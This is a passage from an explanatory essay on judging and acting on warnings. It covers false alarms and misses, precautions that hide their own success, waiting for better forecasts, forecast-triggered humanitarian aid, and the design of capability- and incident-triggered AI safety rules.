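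Missed events damage trust as well. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. They spent less when forecasts gave many false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts often missed extremes, they spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer believed an all-clear.

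False alarms probably reduce compliance in some places, but none of these studies measured how compliance changes with the warning threshold, which is needed to apply the model. The effects they found also look too small to justify a large increase in the threshold. The flood service, for example, would have to lose more than half of its audience before such an increase was justified.

### Penalties for lost trust

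*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) includes two penalties in its calculation of relative value. One is for repeated false alarms, which can erode trust. The other is for repeated misses, because a second disaster can do more damage to a city that has not recovered from the first. The penalties apply to consecutive errors, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility Guide* (2026) to the study's code.

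One study compared two ECMWF models, one based on physics and one on AI, using a year of five-day forecasts of heat and wind for cities in southern Europe and South Asia. In some southern European cities, the physics model caught more of the extremes and was worth more when protection was cheap. The AI model raised fewer false alarms and was worth more when protection was expensive. The results depended heavily on the assumed sizes of the penalties.

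If only consecutive errors count, one correct warning ends a run of false alarms. People who warn of an AI catastrophe can't recover their credibility this way, because their warning would prove correct only when the catastrophe happened.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. The highway engineer doesn't have this problem, because salt prevents crashes but the weather record still shows the frost. Most AI precautions are meant to prevent the catastrophe itself, so if one succeeded, there would be no evidence that it had been needed.

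Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of disaster on 100 occasions, and 20 disasters would occur if nobody acted. People take a precaution every time, which prevents 18 of them. Only two disasters happen, so the forecasters seem to have exaggerated the risk tenfold. A user who recalibrated from this record would treat a 20% forecast as 2%. If the precaution's break-even probability were 5%, the user would stop taking it, and disasters would then follow about 20% of such forecasts.

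The remedy is to forecast what will happen without the precaution and to record when people take it. The evaluator can then score the forecasts for the times when nobody acted. When everybody acted, the evaluator has to look for evidence of what the precaution prevented. For example, if a flood barrier holds back high water, a gauge shows that the water rose above street level. If a safety test finds a dangerous ability before a model is released, other people can check the result.

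Without such signs, a quiet period is weak evidence about whether AI warnings were right. Suppose a minister gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts the risk over some period at 20% and one who puts it near zero. If the period passes quietly and nobody took precautions, the first forecaster's weight should fall from 50% to 44%. If precautions removed nine-tenths of the risk, it should fall only to 49.5%. Critics therefore can't count every quiet year as a false alarm, and those who gave the warning can't count it as a success, because then no outcome could count against them.

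Later events sometimes show whether a warning was exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. The delay might explain a lack of harm before the release, but not the absence of a wave of serious misuse afterwards, so the fear about that model looks exaggerated.

Acting on a warning can be the right decision even if the alarm proves false. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* describes the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean. The feared eruption never came, but later assessments found the evacuation justified. Failures to warn people before deadly eruptions elsewhere drew lasting criticism.

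### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

If a forecast is weak today but may be better next year, a government can postpone the decision. Whether it should wait depends on how well the precaution would still work after the delay.

The government considering the $15 billion precaution is still unsure whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. Suppose it would learn which estimate is right by waiting a year, and that no catastrophe can happen in the meantime. If the precaution still works fully after the wait, waiting costs $9.4 billion on average, as calculated earlier, compared with $15 billion for buying now.

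Now suppose the precaution becomes less effective during the year, for example because companies build the systems it was meant to control.

| Share of the loss the precaution still prevents after a year | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.4 billion | Wait |
| 80% | $12.4 billion | Wait |
| 63% | $15 billion | Either |
| 50% or less | $16.9 billion | Buy now |

In the last row, the government learns the answer too late to use it. Even at a risk of 3%, the weakened precaution has an expected benefit no greater than its cost.

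The government may also be able to start now and stop later. Suppose it can pay $7.5 billion this year and cancel the rest, along with the protection, if the risk proves to be 0.38%. If the risk is 3%, it pays the full $15 billion. If the risk is 0.38%, it has spent $7.5 billion and still faces an average loss of $3.8 billion. The average cost over both cases is $13.15 billion, less than a full commitment would cost. This is also cheaper than waiting if a year's delay would reduce the precaution's effect to less than 75% of what it would be now.

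Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, but also a reason to hold back when the protective action could itself cause such harm. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies of it, so a rule against releasing a dangerous one has to come before the release. A mandatory safety test is easy to drop if it proves useless. A long halt to AI development is harder to undo, because people who would have lived longer with medicine that AI helped develop may have died by the time it ends.

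All of these sums depend on the government getting an answer during the year of waiting. If it doesn't, it faces the same choice with a weaker precaution. Anyone who proposes waiting should be able to say what they expect to learn, and by when.

### Aid that a forecast releases

Humanitarian organisations face this choice before floods, storms and droughts. They used to send most aid after a disaster, but some now agree in advance on a plan, a budget and a forecast that will trigger the funding. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners and conducted six interviews about these schemes for *Managing basis risks effectively*.

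In their main illustration, the scheme acts when the forecast probability reaches 75%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no disaster follows one trigger in four. A lower threshold would give people more time to prepare but waste more money on false alarms. For some hazards, no threshold works, because the forecast becomes reliable enough only when too little time is left to act. This was mostly true of tropical cyclones until aid organisations learned to act within the two or three days available. Thompson and Gibbins name three ways to solve this problem: act faster, accept a less certain forecast or improve the forecast. They suggest using uncertain forecasts to trigger cheap measures that nobody would regret if no disaster came.

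Organisers could in principle choose the threshold by comparing costs and losses, but in practice they compromise. Local officials distrust triggers they don't understand, so organisers prefer simple ones, even if they are less accurate. Reinsurers, who cover a scheme against paying out more than it has, require a trigger that they can measure and write into a contract. Organisers often choose a forecast because it is available and comes from a respected provider, without checking how well it predicts the relevant event. One interviewee didn't trust the forecasting model's estimate of how rare an event was, and adjusted the thresholds until the scheme released money about as often as intended.

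An insurer can average needless payments and missed disasters over many events, as long as the probabilities are right overall. But a correct payment elsewhere does not help a village that floods without receiving aid.

Pople and colleagues (2021), whose work Thompson and Gibbins cite, studied cash that the World Food Programme sent to households in Bangladesh shortly before floods peaked in July 2020. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating than similar households that received no cash. Because the study didn't compare early cash with later cash, it is stronger evidence that the money helped than that the timing did. It also can't show whether the organisers chose the right threshold, because that would require data from many floods and false alarms.

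### AI rules with triggers

Some AI policies similarly impose stricter measures once a model shows a certain ability or causes a certain kind of incident. Several AI companies have adopted such rules for themselves. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could. In the aid organisations' terms, Anthropic acted on a less certain forecast to gain time.

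People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on when the danger will come, which gives it an advantage over long-range probabilities. In the biology forecasts described earlier, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. Suppose a precaution would prevent the whole loss and costs 1% of that loss each year. Suppose also that there is an even chance that AI has those abilities in a given year. The average risk is then 0.9%, below the 1% cost, so a government that had to choose one fixed policy would never buy the precaution. With a reliable test for the abilities, it would buy the precaution only when the risk was 1.5%. Its average annual expense, including expected losses, would fall from 0.9% to 0.65% of the whole loss.

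The 1.5% is still a judgement. A trigger removes the need to forecast when an ability will appear, but someone must still estimate how dangerous it would be.

A trigger can also do worse than constant protection if the test is poor. Suppose the same precaution costs only 0.5% of the loss each year. Protecting only after a perfect test would cost 0.4% on average. But whenever the test misses the abilities, the government faces a 1.5% risk unprotected. If the test misses them more than one time in five, protecting every year is cheaper, so a trigger is a poor choice for cheap precautions.

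The trigger can come too late even when the test is accurate. METR's record for programming tasks, for example, went from 1.5 hours to 3.1 hours with a single model. A rule requiring companies to start preparing safeguards at two hours and have them in place at three would have left no time between the two steps. If safeguards take a year to build, the trigger has to be an ability that appears at least a year before the dangerous one, and nobody knows the interval in advance. Companies could instead build the safeguards early and use the trigger only to decide when to switch them on.

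Incidents are better evidence of harm than test results, but they come later. The incident reports that California and New York require could serve as triggers if lawmakers decided beforehand which incidents should lead to which measures. Smaller disasters may well precede a catastrophe, since LEAP's experts consider them far more likely, but they may be of a different kind. A fatal software error in a hospital, for example, would give little warning of an AI takeover. And if the first serious incident is the catastrophe itself, the measures it triggers would come too late to prevent it.

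A rule also fails if nobody measures the trigger, or if the people who measure it stand to lose from the result. A company that tests its own model has a reason to choose an easy test or to read a borderline score generously. An outside evaluator with access to the model would reduce this problem, though only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Some aid organisations use a committee to handle unforeseen dangers. The Start Fund, which pays for early humanitarian action, has released money ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in cross-border displacement in Costa Rica, neither of which fitted a preset forecast. A committee on AI could respond to surprises in the same way, but it would be slower and less consistent than a fixed rule, and companies would find it easier to lobby.
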